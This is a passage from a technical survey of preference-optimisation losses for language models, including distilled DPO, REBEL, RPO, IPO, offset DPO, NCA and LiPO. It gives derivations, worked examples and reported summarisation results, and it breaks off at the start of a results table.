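For summaries A and B, the loss is zero when the implicit gap is 0.2. The pairs need no labels, because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of both gaps and leaves the loss unchanged. A developer can therefore use any number of unlabelled pairs, and can score each answer once before training. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy.

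Theorem 1 gives conditions under which minimising this loss over all possible policies yields the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the standard objective:

- The reference policy gives every possible answer some probability.
- The data distribution gives some probability to every prompt and to every pair of answers to it.
- The reward is deterministic and finite.

The reward does not have to come from a Bradley-Terry model. The proof of the theorem starts with $\pi^*$, which has zero loss because its implicit gaps equal the reward gaps. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss, so under full coverage its implicit gap equals the reward gap on every pair. Its implicit reward can then differ from $r$ only by a constant for each prompt, so the two policies are the same.

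The second condition, coverage, is harder to meet because no dataset contains every pair of texts. On a fixed dataset, distilled DPO therefore has the same weakness as BRAIn. If the data for a prompt contain only summaries A and B, both could become a thousand times less likely without changing the loss.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, apply the same kind of regression repeatedly to fresh samples. The derivation follows DPO's, but the penalty measures distance from the current policy $\pi_t$ instead of a fixed reference policy:

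1. In round $t$, look for the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$.
2. The solution is $\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}/Z(x)$.
3. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\big[\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\big]$. One could train a policy to satisfy this equation by minimising the squared difference between its two sides, but $Z(x)$ is unknown.
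4. Subtracting the equation for a second answer $y'$ removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the loss

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

The first answer comes from the current policy, and the second from either the same policy or a fixed dataset. The factor $1/\eta$ has the same role as $\beta$ in distilled DPO.

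When the reference point moves each round, the reward gap determines the size of each step, but the steps continue towards the highest reward. These steps are the updates of mirror descent, a standard optimisation algorithm. If every regression were exact, the policy after $T$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta T r(x,y)}$. With $\eta = 1$ and a starting policy that writes A and B equally often, A would be 1.2 times as likely as B after one round and 7.4 times as likely after ten. A developer who wants the final policy to stay close to the original model has to limit the number of rounds or include a penalty in the reward.

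Gao and colleagues contrast REBEL with PPO, which limits each update by clipping the change in an answer's probability. PPO uses the same clipping range for every answer, whereas in REBEL the size of the change depends on the reward gap.

### KL divergence between predicted preferences

The chip maker NVIDIA introduced Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). A reward model had chosen the winner in most of the company's training pairs. The report argues that DPO, by widening the gap even on near-ties, made the policy "unlearn" good losing answers. RPO instead trains the policy to predict the same preference probability as the reward model. Write $p = \sigma(\eta\Delta_r)$ for the reward model's probability that $y_1$ wins and $q = \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$ for the policy's. The loss is

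$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This loss is the KL divergence between two biased coins. For A and B with the scale $\eta = 1$, the reward model's coin lands on A 55% of the time. The loss differs from DPO with soft labels only by a term that does not depend on the policy, so the two have the same gradient.

NVIDIA started RPO from a model it had already trained with DPO and ran three rounds, each using the previous round's model as the reference policy. It also kept a small fine-tuning term on the chosen answers. That term pushes the policy to keep those answers likely, which the KL loss alone does not do.

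*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends RPO to $K$ answers. The KL version compares a softmax over the scaled rewards with a softmax over the implicit rewards. With $\eta = \beta = 1$, this is the same as BRAIn's loss if BRAIn samples its answers from the reference policy. When BRAIn samples from an updated policy instead, it uses importance weights to correct for the change, but RPO has no such correction.

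The squared version of RPO subtracts the average reward of the other $K-1$ answers from each answer's reward, and does the same with the implicit rewards, which cancels the unknown constant for each prompt. If the answers are fresh samples from the policy, the gradient is the same as in REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning method. Matching reward gaps on fresh samples is therefore sometimes the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. PPO does not fit this framework, because it assigns credit to individual tokens and RPO works with whole answers.

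### The same target can train differently

For A and B at an implicit gap of 1.0, DPO widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, while the KL loss, like BRAIn, narrows it with a weight of 0.18. Sun and colleagues use half the squared error, which narrows the gap with a weight of 0.8, the difference between the implicit gap and the reward gap. In the table below, positive weights widen the gap and negative weights narrow it.

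| Target gap | Current implicit gap | Weight, KL loss | Weight, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.18 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.45 | +3 |
| 10 | 5 | +0.007 | +5 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.007 | −5 |

When both gaps are small, the squared loss has about four times the weight of the KL loss, which a different learning rate would offset. When both are large, the KL loss is small even if the gaps differ widely. Gaps of 5 and 10, for example, imply that people prefer the better answer 99.3% and 99.995% of the time, which are nearly the same prediction. The squared loss depends only on the difference between the gaps, so a difference of 5 has the same effect whether the gaps are small or large.

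Both losses are zero at the same policy, so this matters only when the policy can't fit every pair. Suppose two pairs with target gaps of 0.2 and 10 have to share a single implicit gap. The squared loss is lowest at the average of the targets, 5.1. The KL loss is lowest where the policy's preference probability is the average of the two target probabilities, 55% and 99.995%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.2. Compared with the KL loss, the squared loss fits the large gap better and the near-tie worse.

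Which compromise is better depends on where the scores came from. When $\eta = 1$, the KL loss close to the target is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_r)^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ also measures how much information one comparison provides about a gap. The KL loss therefore suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because it gives little weight to large gaps, which comparisons measure poorly. Squared error suits ratings whose noise is about the same for gaps of every size.

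Saturation also has a drawback. When the policy's implicit gap on a pair is far too large but the target is also large, the KL loss barely corrects it. Viano and colleagues found RPO difficult to tune, which they attribute to the loss not being smooth. The KL loss is smooth everywhere, so its flatness at large gaps seems a more likely cause.

### DPO and IPO as fixed targets

Sun and colleagues show that several losses that don't use a reward gap also fit the RPO formula, with a fixed number in place of $\eta\Delta_r$. DPO is the KL loss with an infinite target gap, which makes the probability $p$ equal to 1 and reduces the loss to $-\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$. A variant called cDPO allows for wrong labels by assuming a share $c$ of them are right, which sets the target gap at $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. If $c = 0.9$, the target is 2.2 for every pair.

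Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023 to limit DPO's overfitting, uses squared error and a constant target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

IPO's target is finite because of the objective behind the loss. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the general form, which covers RLHF and DPO as well:

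$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution of opponents and $\Psi$ is an increasing function. For RLHF and DPO, $\Psi$ is the inverse of the logistic function, which turns a preference probability back into a reward gap and goes to infinity as the probability approaches 1. IPO uses the probability itself, so an answer's reward is its average chance of beating an opponent and cannot exceed 1. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the best difference in log-ratios between two answers is the difference between their rewards, divided by $\tau$. For IPO, this is at most $1/\tau$.

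In principle, these win probabilities could carry information about the reward gaps. Suppose opponents are drawn evenly from the four summaries discussed earlier, and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the first case, where A and B are nearly tied, A wins 72% of the time and B wins 69%. In the second, where A is far better, A wins 81% and B wins 49%. IPO's ideal difference in log-ratios is therefore $0.03/\tau$ in the first case and $0.32/\tau$ in the second.

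Hard labels from a reward model remove this distinction. If the higher-scoring summary always wins, A and B win 87.5% and 62.5% of the time in both cases, and the ideal difference is $0.25/\tau$ in both. IPO then keeps the gaps bounded but ignores the size of the gaps in the reward model's scores. Its ideal gap also depends on the other answers in the data. The formula for the optimal policy in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) includes the sampling distribution, so the same two answers can have different ideal gaps when they are compared with strong answers than when they are compared with weak ones.

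A finite target also leaves some of the reference policy's mistakes in place. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's margin is relative to the reference policy. Suppose that policy writes the losing answer five times as often as the winning one, and $\tau = 0.5$. When the loss reaches zero, the trained policy still writes the losing answer about 1.8 times as often. The same happens with a target equal to the reward gap, since the standard objective also balances reward against distance from the reference policy.

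### Combining labels with gaps

Other methods keep DPO's label and use the gap to adjust the loss. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset $m$ from the implicit gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta - m).$$

The offset is a scale factor times an increasing function of the difference between the two answers' scores. A factor of zero gives DPO. The scores can come from a reward model, from a classifier that detects toxic text, or from human ratings.

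The derivation adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each answer's implicit reward. DPO maximises the probability that the winner's noisy reward is higher, which is $\sigma(\Delta_\theta)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Offset DPO maximises the probability that it is higher by more than $m$, which is $\sigma(\Delta_\theta - m)$.

The offset is a minimum for the implicit gap rather than a target, because the loss keeps falling after the gap passes $m$. With hard labels, there is still no finite gap that minimizes it. Any positive offset makes training widen a gap more strongly than DPO would, even on a near-tie. For A and B at an implicit gap of 1.0, an offset equal to their reward gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.31, slightly more than DPO's 0.27.

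In their experiments, Amini and colleagues used the logarithm of the score difference instead, which is negative when the difference is below 1. At the start of training, a pair whose scores differ by 0.2 then has a weight of 0.17, and a pair whose scores differ by 3 has a weight of 0.75. DPO gives both pairs a starting weight of 0.5.

RDPO, by Viano and colleagues, has almost the same formula but a different derivation. It assumes that the developer wants to maximise the sum of an unknown reward $r$, which the labels reveal, and a known rating $\hat r$ with weight $\beta/\beta_1$. The optimal policy is then

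$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\right).$$

Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_{\hat r}\right).$$

RDPO is offset DPO with an offset proportional to the rating gap. A smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. If the labels disagree as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the loss has a finite minimum, where the implicit gap equals the gap implied by the labels plus the weighted rating gap. With $\beta_1 = \beta$ and accurate ratings, the implicit gap between A and B is 0.4, so using the ratings also halves the KL penalty. With hard labels, RDPO has no finite minimum either.

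RIPO, a variant that replaces the logistic loss with IPO's squared error, does have a target. It is the weighted rating gap plus ½, which comes to 0.7 for A and B if $\beta_1 = \beta$.

ML-RDPO, from the same paper, treats labels and ratings as two separate measurements of one reward. Besides the Bradley-Terry labels and the Gaussian rating noise of variance $V$ described earlier, it assumes that the two are independent given the answers. The likelihood of both observations is then a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

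$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\theta) + \frac{(\Delta_{\hat r} - \Delta_\theta)^2}{2V}.$$

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second is distilled DPO with a weight that grows as the ratings become more precise. For A and B at an implicit gap of 1.0 with $V = 1$, the first term widens the gap with a weight of 0.27 and the second narrows it with a weight of 0.8, so the gap shrinks. If A always wins, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.56 with $V = 1$ and just above 0.2 with $V = 0.01$. Because the terms are separate, a developer can use pairs that have only ratings or only a label, whereas RDPO needs both for every pair.

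Viano and colleagues also describe MaPPO, a 2025 method that multiplies the losing answer's $\beta$ by the rating gap. For A and B, the loser's log-ratio then counts a fifth as much as the winner's. The partition functions no longer cancel, so MaPPO doesn't match an implicit gap to a reward gap. But when the rating gap is below 1, its loss rises if both answers become less likely by the same factor, while DPO's loss stays the same.

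### Contrastive losses with explicit rewards

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from a guessing game. Of $K$ answers to a prompt, one comes from the optimal policy and the others from the reference policy. Given the rewards, the probability that answer $i$ is the one from the optimal policy is

$$t_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},$$

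where $\alpha$ is a temperature. Training the policy to make the same guesses gives the loss they call InfoNCA:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K t_i \log \frac{e^{\beta\rho_\theta(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\rho_\theta(y_j)}}.$$

This is the same as the KL loss for $K$ answers, apart from a term that does not depend on the policy. The three methods therefore reach essentially the same formula: BRAIn from Bayes' rule, RPO from matching implicit rewards, and InfoNCA from a classification problem. With two answers, InfoNCA becomes DPO as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

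InfoNCA, like every loss that depends only on gaps, also does not control the probability of each answer on its own. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of IPO, which only keeps the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to the reference policy's.

A second loss, NCA, addresses this by changing the game. The policy now sees a single answer and guesses whether it came from the optimal policy or the reference policy. The loss is

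$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K \Big[t_i \log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(y_i)\big) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\rho_\theta(y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term makes an answer more likely and the second makes it less likely. They balance when $\beta\rho_\theta(y_i) = \log(K t_i)$, so each answer has its own target, which is never negative for the best answer in the sample. For summaries A and B with $\alpha = 1$, the targets are +0.095 and −0.105, which differ by 0.2, as in the other reward-matching losses. Unlike those losses, the NCA loss would rise sharply if both summaries became a thousand times less likely.

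That guarantee depends on an estimate of each prompt's constant. In theory, the constant is an average over everything the reference policy might write, but Chen and colleagues estimate it from the $K$ answers at hand. If all $K$ answers are poor, NCA still raises the probability of the best one.

The table compares the losses when the higher-scoring answer always wins. "Order" means which answer won.

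| Loss | Information used | Implicit gap at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Order | Infinite |
| cDPO | Order, assumed share of correct labels $c$ | $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ for every pair |
| IPO, with $\beta=\tau$ | Order | ½ for every pair |
| Distilled DPO | Reward gap | $\Delta_r$ |
| REBEL | Reward gap | $\Delta_r$, measured from the current policy |
| RPO with KL loss | Reward gap | $\eta\Delta_r$ |
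| BRAIn | Scores of all sampled answers | $\Delta_r$ |
| InfoNCA | Scores of all sampled answers | $\Delta_r/\alpha$ |
| NCA | Scores of all sampled answers | $\Delta_r/\alpha$, with a target for each answer |
| Offset DPO, RDPO | Order and gap | Infinite |
| RIPO | Order and gap | $\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta_{\hat r} + \frac12$ |
| ML-RDPO | Order and gap | Slightly above $\Delta_{\hat r}$ if $V$ is small |

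The entries for IPO and RIPO apply to a pair that shares no answers with other pairs.

### Converting rewards into log-probabilities

A loss that matches gaps needs a conversion rate between reward units and log-probabilities. In RPO, a reward gap of $\Delta_r$ corresponds to a difference of $\eta\Delta_r/\beta$ in log-ratios. With $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 0.2 between A and B becomes a difference of 2, so the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 7.4 times what it was under the reference policy.

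The scale $\eta$ accounts for the different units that reward models use. A Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1 already gives scores in log-odds, so $\eta = 1$ preserves its predicted preferences. A reward model that predicts ratings on a five-point scale gives gaps in rating points, so $\eta$ sets the log-odds per point.

The squared-error loss depends only on the ratio $\eta/\beta$, apart from a constant factor. For the KL loss, the ratio determines where the minimum is, but $\eta$ separately determines how soon the loss saturates. At $\eta = 1$, the reward model's probability that A beats B is 55%. It rises to 88% at $\eta = 10$ and almost 100% at $\eta = 100$, where the target gap is 20. With $\eta$ that large, the KL loss trains on A and B almost exactly as DPO does, even though it takes the reward gap as an input.

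Sun and colleagues therefore fixed $\eta$ at 1 for squared error and searched values between 1 and 100 for the KL loss on offline data. So two RPO runs with the same reward model can use its reward gaps very differently.

### Distilling from several reward models

Matching a reward model's gaps also means copying its errors. Fisch and colleagues propose a pessimistic version that uses a set $S$ of plausible reward models and looks for a policy that does well under the worst of them:

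$$\max_\pi\; \min_{r_i \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_i(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_i(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. Subtracting the reference policy's mean reward matters because two reward models can differ by a constant that means nothing. The set has to be chosen with care. A small set may contain no good reward model, while a very varied one will penalise almost any change, so the policy stays close to the reference.

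By Theorem 2, the solution is the policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ among those that are optimal for a single reward model in the set. Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often, $\beta = 1, and the set contains two reward models that score A higher than B by 0.2 and 2.0. Their optimal policies produce A 55% and 88% of the time. The pessimistic solution is the 55% policy, because it improves on the reference under both models, while the 88% policy does worse than the reference under the first model once the penalty is included.

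If the second model's gap were −2.0, the reference policy would have the best worst case. That policy is optimal for neither model, but it is optimal for a weighted average of the two whose gap is zero, so the theorem holds in such cases only if the set includes averages of its members.

In practice, they minimise

$$\min_{r_i \in S} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

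choosing the best-fitting reward model afresh for each batch. The first term alone is not pessimistic, because it lets the policy follow whichever model is easiest to match. The caution comes from the second term, which has the same gradient as fine-tuning on the reference policy's own answers. It also counteracts the problem of both answers becoming rare.

Even with a single reward model, the second term lets the policy's gaps differ somewhat from the model's if that keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues show that this amounts to pessimism over all rewards whose gaps are close enough to the model's, measured by mean squared difference. Adding the same term to the DPO loss gives pessimistic DPO, which needs no reward model and has finite gaps.

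### Losses without an implicit reward

All the reward-matching losses so far measure change from a reference policy, as does the standard objective. *Explicit Preference Optimization* argues that this is a flaw when the reference policy is already good on some prompts. Its argument covers a broad class of losses, including DPO and IPO, that apply one fixed function to the difference between two answers' log-ratios. Under mild assumptions, if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal. The implicit gap starts at zero on every pair, and the loss falls when the gap moves away from zero, whether or not the policy needs to change.

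The theorem does not directly cover losses with a separate target for each pair, but the same thing can happen with them. Suppose the reference policy already writes A 1.22 times as often as B, which matches people's preference for A under the Bradley-Terry model. Distilled DPO with $\beta = 1$ would raise the ratio to 1.49. This is an improvement if the developer wants a higher average reward, but an overshoot if the goal is a policy that writes answers in proportion to people's preferences.

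The paper's own losses, called EXPO, serve the second goal. They penalise departures from the reference policy directly, without an implicit reward. The formulas contain the true preference probabilities, which nobody observes, but the paper shows how to estimate the gradient without bias from labelled pairs. EXPO can therefore use the strength of a preference without a reward model's scores, but only if the labels record how often people disagree.

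## Does using the gap improve summarisation?

To test whether using the size of the reward gap improves a summariser, an experiment should vary only whether training uses that size, and keep the reward model, the sampled summaries, the amount of training and the shape of the loss the same. BRAIn beat DPO-sft by about four points on TL;DR, but it also compared more summaries with one another, so this result does not isolate the effect of the gap's size. Several other TL;DR experiments come closer, but each leaves something uncontrolled.

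### REBEL against iterative DPO

Gao and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison, testing REBEL against iterative DPO. In each round, both methods draw two summaries of a post from the current policy, score them with the same reward model, and measure change from the current policy. The batch size, learning rate and number of passes over each batch were also the same. The main difference is that REBEL fits the reward gap by squared error, while iterative DPO applies the DPO loss to a label marking the higher-scoring summary.

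Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the posters' own on 600 test posts. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds for the win rates. Plain DPO learned from the human comparisons, without fresh samples.

| Method | 1.4B: win rate | Reward | KL | 2.8B: win rate | Reward | KL |
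|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 24.9 ± 2.7% | −0.51 | – | 28.2 ± 2.3% | −0.38 | – |
| DPO | 42.7 ± 1.8% | 0.10 | 29.6 | 53.7 ± 1.6% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 ± 1.3% | 1.73 | 29.7 | 63.1 ± 1.4% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7 ± 1.4% | 1.74 | 29.3 | 67.4 ± 1.3% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1 ± 1.4% | 1.84 | 32.6 | 70.2 ± 1.3% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

REBEL beat iterative DPO by 7.9 points at the smaller size and 7.1 at the larger, and both leads are at least five times the standard deviation across seeds. That standard deviation may not capture the uncertainty from the small number of test posts. If every run used the same 600 posts, the standard error of each difference could be as high as 2.9 points, but a seven-point lead would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

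PPO, which also uses the size of the reward, beat iterative DPO by more than four points at both model sizes. REBEL's lead over PPO was only about three points, which is within the uncertainty from the test posts.

Gao and colleagues did not run iterative DPO at 6.9 billion parameters. REBEL won 78.1% of comparisons and plain DPO won 68.4%. The figures for PPO (77.6%) and RLOO (74.2% with two summaries per post, 77.9% with four) came from earlier papers. REBEL, PPO and RLOO all use the size of the reward, so the near-tie between their best results doesn't show whether the size matters. It does suggest that REBEL can match RLOO's best result with half as many summaries.

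The reward model's scores are a poor measure of summary quality here. At 2.8 billion parameters, plain DPO scored slightly higher than iterative DPO, but its win rate was more than nine points lower and it had moved more than twice as far from the reference policy. REBEL's 0.07 reward advantage at that size would therefore mean little without the win rates.

### What else could explain REBEL's lead?

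REBEL moved slightly further from the reference policy than iterative DPO, which could have helped it. Gao and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with different values of $\eta$, the number that converts reward gaps into log-probabilities:

| $\eta$ | KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 55.5% |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 59.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.0 | 70.2% |
| 2.0 | 16.9 | 62.5% |

In these runs, policies with higher KL divergence did better, by roughly 0.6 points per unit at the upper end. At that rate, REBEL's higher KL divergence would explain about half a point of its lead over iterative DPO at 2.8 billion parameters and about two points at 1.4 billion.

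Tuning is a more serious concern. REBEL scored below iterative DPO's 63.1% at every value of $\eta$ except 1.0. Gao and colleagues ran iterative DPO with $\beta = 0.05$ and report no similar search over $\beta$. A better value might have brought iterative DPO closer to REBEL's best result. A larger $\eta$ should also mean larger steps, yet $\eta = 2$ moved the policy less than $\eta = 1$, so some of the variation in the table may come from unstable training.

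REBEL's lead could also come from the change in loss from logistic to squared. Running IPO on fresh samples would test this, because IPO uses squared error but gives every pair the same target. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) provides a partial test, reporting TL;DR win rates of 78.5% for DPO, 78.3% for SLiC and 76.3% for IPO, all trained online on a language model's preferences. Squared error gave no advantage when the labels recorded only which response was preferred, so it probably does not explain REBEL's lead.

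The two methods also treat near-ties differently. REBEL with $\eta = 1$ stops separating summaries A and B, whose scores differ by 0.2, once their log-ratios also differ by 0.2. Iterative DPO with $\beta = 0.05$ starts with a weight of 0.5 on the pair, and the weight is still 0.27 when the log-ratios differ by 20. It therefore keeps separating A and B throughout its four passes over a batch.

Iterative DPO also loses some information about the KL penalty, which both methods subtract from each summary's reward to keep the trained model close to the original. REBEL uses the full size of this penalty, but in iterative DPO the penalty matters only if it changes which summary scores higher. Some of REBEL's advantage may therefore come from following the penalty more closely, and not from using the size of the difference in quality between summaries.

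The printed formula for iterative DPO appears to misplace the sign of the reward difference, putting it outside the logarithm. When the first summary in a pair loses, this makes the weight on the update grow as the policy learns, whereas in DPO it shrinks. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a log-ratio difference of 4, the weight would be 0.55 under the printed formula and 0.45 under DPO, so the error would matter little even if the code shared it.

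### Matching gaps on a fixed set of summaries

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, ran a similar comparison without fresh samples. A fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote 16 summaries of each post, and a reward model scored them. DPO, SLiC and RRHF learned from the order of the scores. Their method, value-based calibration (VCB), used the same squared error as distilled DPO, but first divided each reward gap by the standard deviation of that post's scores.

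VCB beat DPO under three kinds of judge. When GPT-4 compared their summaries, VCB's win rate was 20.9 percentage points higher than DPO's. A public reward model, separate from the one used in training, scored VCB's summary higher 56.4% of the time. In a small sample judged by two PhD students, VCB won 45.5% of comparisons, lost 28.5% and tied 26%. VCB also beat DPO on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, which the models had not trained on, winning 54.3% of comparisons and losing 37.8%.

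VCB's loss also gave extra weight to the pairs that the policy fitted worst. Mao and colleagues introduced this weighting to speed up training. The DPO baseline did not have it, so the comparison can't show how much of VCB's lead came from the reward gaps.

VCB's gaps, like the standardised scores in Kaddour's TPO, keep their relative spacing within a post but lose their overall size. So any gain from using the gaps did not come from concentrating on the posts where the choice of summary mattered most.

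The targets were also extreme. At the conversion rate Mao and colleagues used, a gap of one standard deviation corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 20, which would multiply one summary's probability relative to the other's by about 500 million. One pass over the data is unlikely to bring the model close to such targets. While the model is far from a target, squared error scales each pair's gradient roughly in proportion to its reward gap, so the gap probably acted more as a weight than as a target.

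### LiPO: using the gap as a weight

A developer who wants only this weighting can keep the DPO loss and multiply it by a number that grows with the gap. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this for lists of answers in *LiPO*. Some of them also worked on RSO.

In their experiments, a fine-tuned T5-large model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter model compared every pair and estimated each answer's probability of winning. The label $\psi_i$ is answer $i$'s average probability of winning against the list, so it lies between 0 and 1. The best-performing loss, LiPO-λ, is

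$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LiPO-}\lambda} = -\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+k_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+k_j)}\right| \log \sigma(\Delta_{ij}),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the policy's implicit gap between the two answers and $k_i$ is answer $i$'s place in the policy's current ranking. The last factor is the usual DPO loss. The first gives more weight to pairs with very different labels, and the second to pairs near the top of the ranking. The second factor is about 20 times as large for the top two places as for the seventh and eighth. The formula comes from research on search engines, where the first few results matter most.

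In the running example of four summaries, LiPO-λ gives the pair A and B much more weight when A is far better than B, because the first factor is then about nine times as large as when the two are nearly tied. Like DPO, LiPO-λ sets no finite target.

Liu and colleagues compared LiPO-λ with several other losses on the same lists. The win rates below come from a version of Google's PaLM 2, which compared each policy's answers with the datasets' reference answers.

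| Loss | Use of label size | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on single answers | Target | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Cross-entropy on single answers | Target | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Softmax over the list | Target | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Hinge loss on all pairs | None | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| DPO on all pairs | None | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| DPO on the full ranking | None | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | Weight | 68.3% | 47.9% |

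LiPO-λ becomes DPO on all pairs if every weight is 1, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the weighting. The weights added 3.1 points on HH, a clear gain, and 1.2 points on TL;DR, which is within the margin of error. Human raters saw a larger difference on TL;DR than on HH. When they chose the best of three summaries on TL;DR, they picked LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO on all pairs and 16% for DPO on the full ranking. On HH, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

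The weights depend on the policy's ranking as well as the labels, so Liu and colleagues also tested replacing each factor with a constant. Keeping both factors worked best on both datasets. Making the first factor constant removes the size of the label differences but keeps the emphasis on the top of the ranking, so that comparison is the most direct evidence in their study that the size helps.

On TL;DR, most losses did better with more than two summaries per post, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew longer. A further test used OpenAssistant, a set of conversations in which people had only ranked the answers. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons and DPO on all pairs won 25.5%. With 155 test prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, some of LiPO-λ's advantage does not depend on knowing how much better one answer is than another.

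The three losses that used label sizes as targets did worst. Squared error on single answers probably did badly because it omits the constant for each prompt. This loss pushes each answer's scaled log-ratio towards its label. The labels average 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.05, so matching them would require an average log-ratio of 10, which would make a typical sampled answer about 22,000 times as likely as before. No policy can do this, because its probabilities must sum to one.

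The softmax loss is harder to dismiss because it has the same form as BRAIn's, but its targets are different. It makes each answer's share proportional to its average probability of winning, whereas BRAIn makes it proportional to $e^r$. When A and B are nearly tied, A's share would be 0.36 and D's 0.11, compared with 0.50 and 0.02 under BRAIn. Liu and colleagues also used $\beta = 0.05$ for every loss, which affects the softmax loss more than DPO because $\beta$ determines how far a finite target moves the policy. The result shows that a poorly chosen target can be worse than no target, but it doesn't show that BRAIn's target is.

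### What if the comparisons favour the wrong length?

Fisch and colleagues tested whether fitting the gaps between a reward model's scores still helps when the reward model was trained on the same comparisons DPO would use, and whether it makes training less sensitive to biased data. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on the human TL;DR comparisons and used it to relabel every pair, so that there was a known reward to recover. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where one was at least 10% longer.

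They then built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. On each set, they trained a small version of PaLM 2 using six methods:

| Method | Target for each pair | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No finite gap | No |
| IPO | The same gap for every pair | No |
| Pessimistic DPO | Finite, but without a reward model | Yes |
| Distilled DPO | One reward model's gap | No |
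| Pessimistic distilled DPO | Near one reward model's gap | Yes |
| Ensemble | Near the closest gap from five reward models | Yes |

Fisch and colleagues trained the reward models only on the biased pairs. They searched over $\beta$ or its IPO equivalent for every method, which makes the comparison with DPO fairer than the one in the REBEL experiments. They scored each policy by its mean reward under the oracle.

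All the policies improved on the reference policy, but by different amounts:

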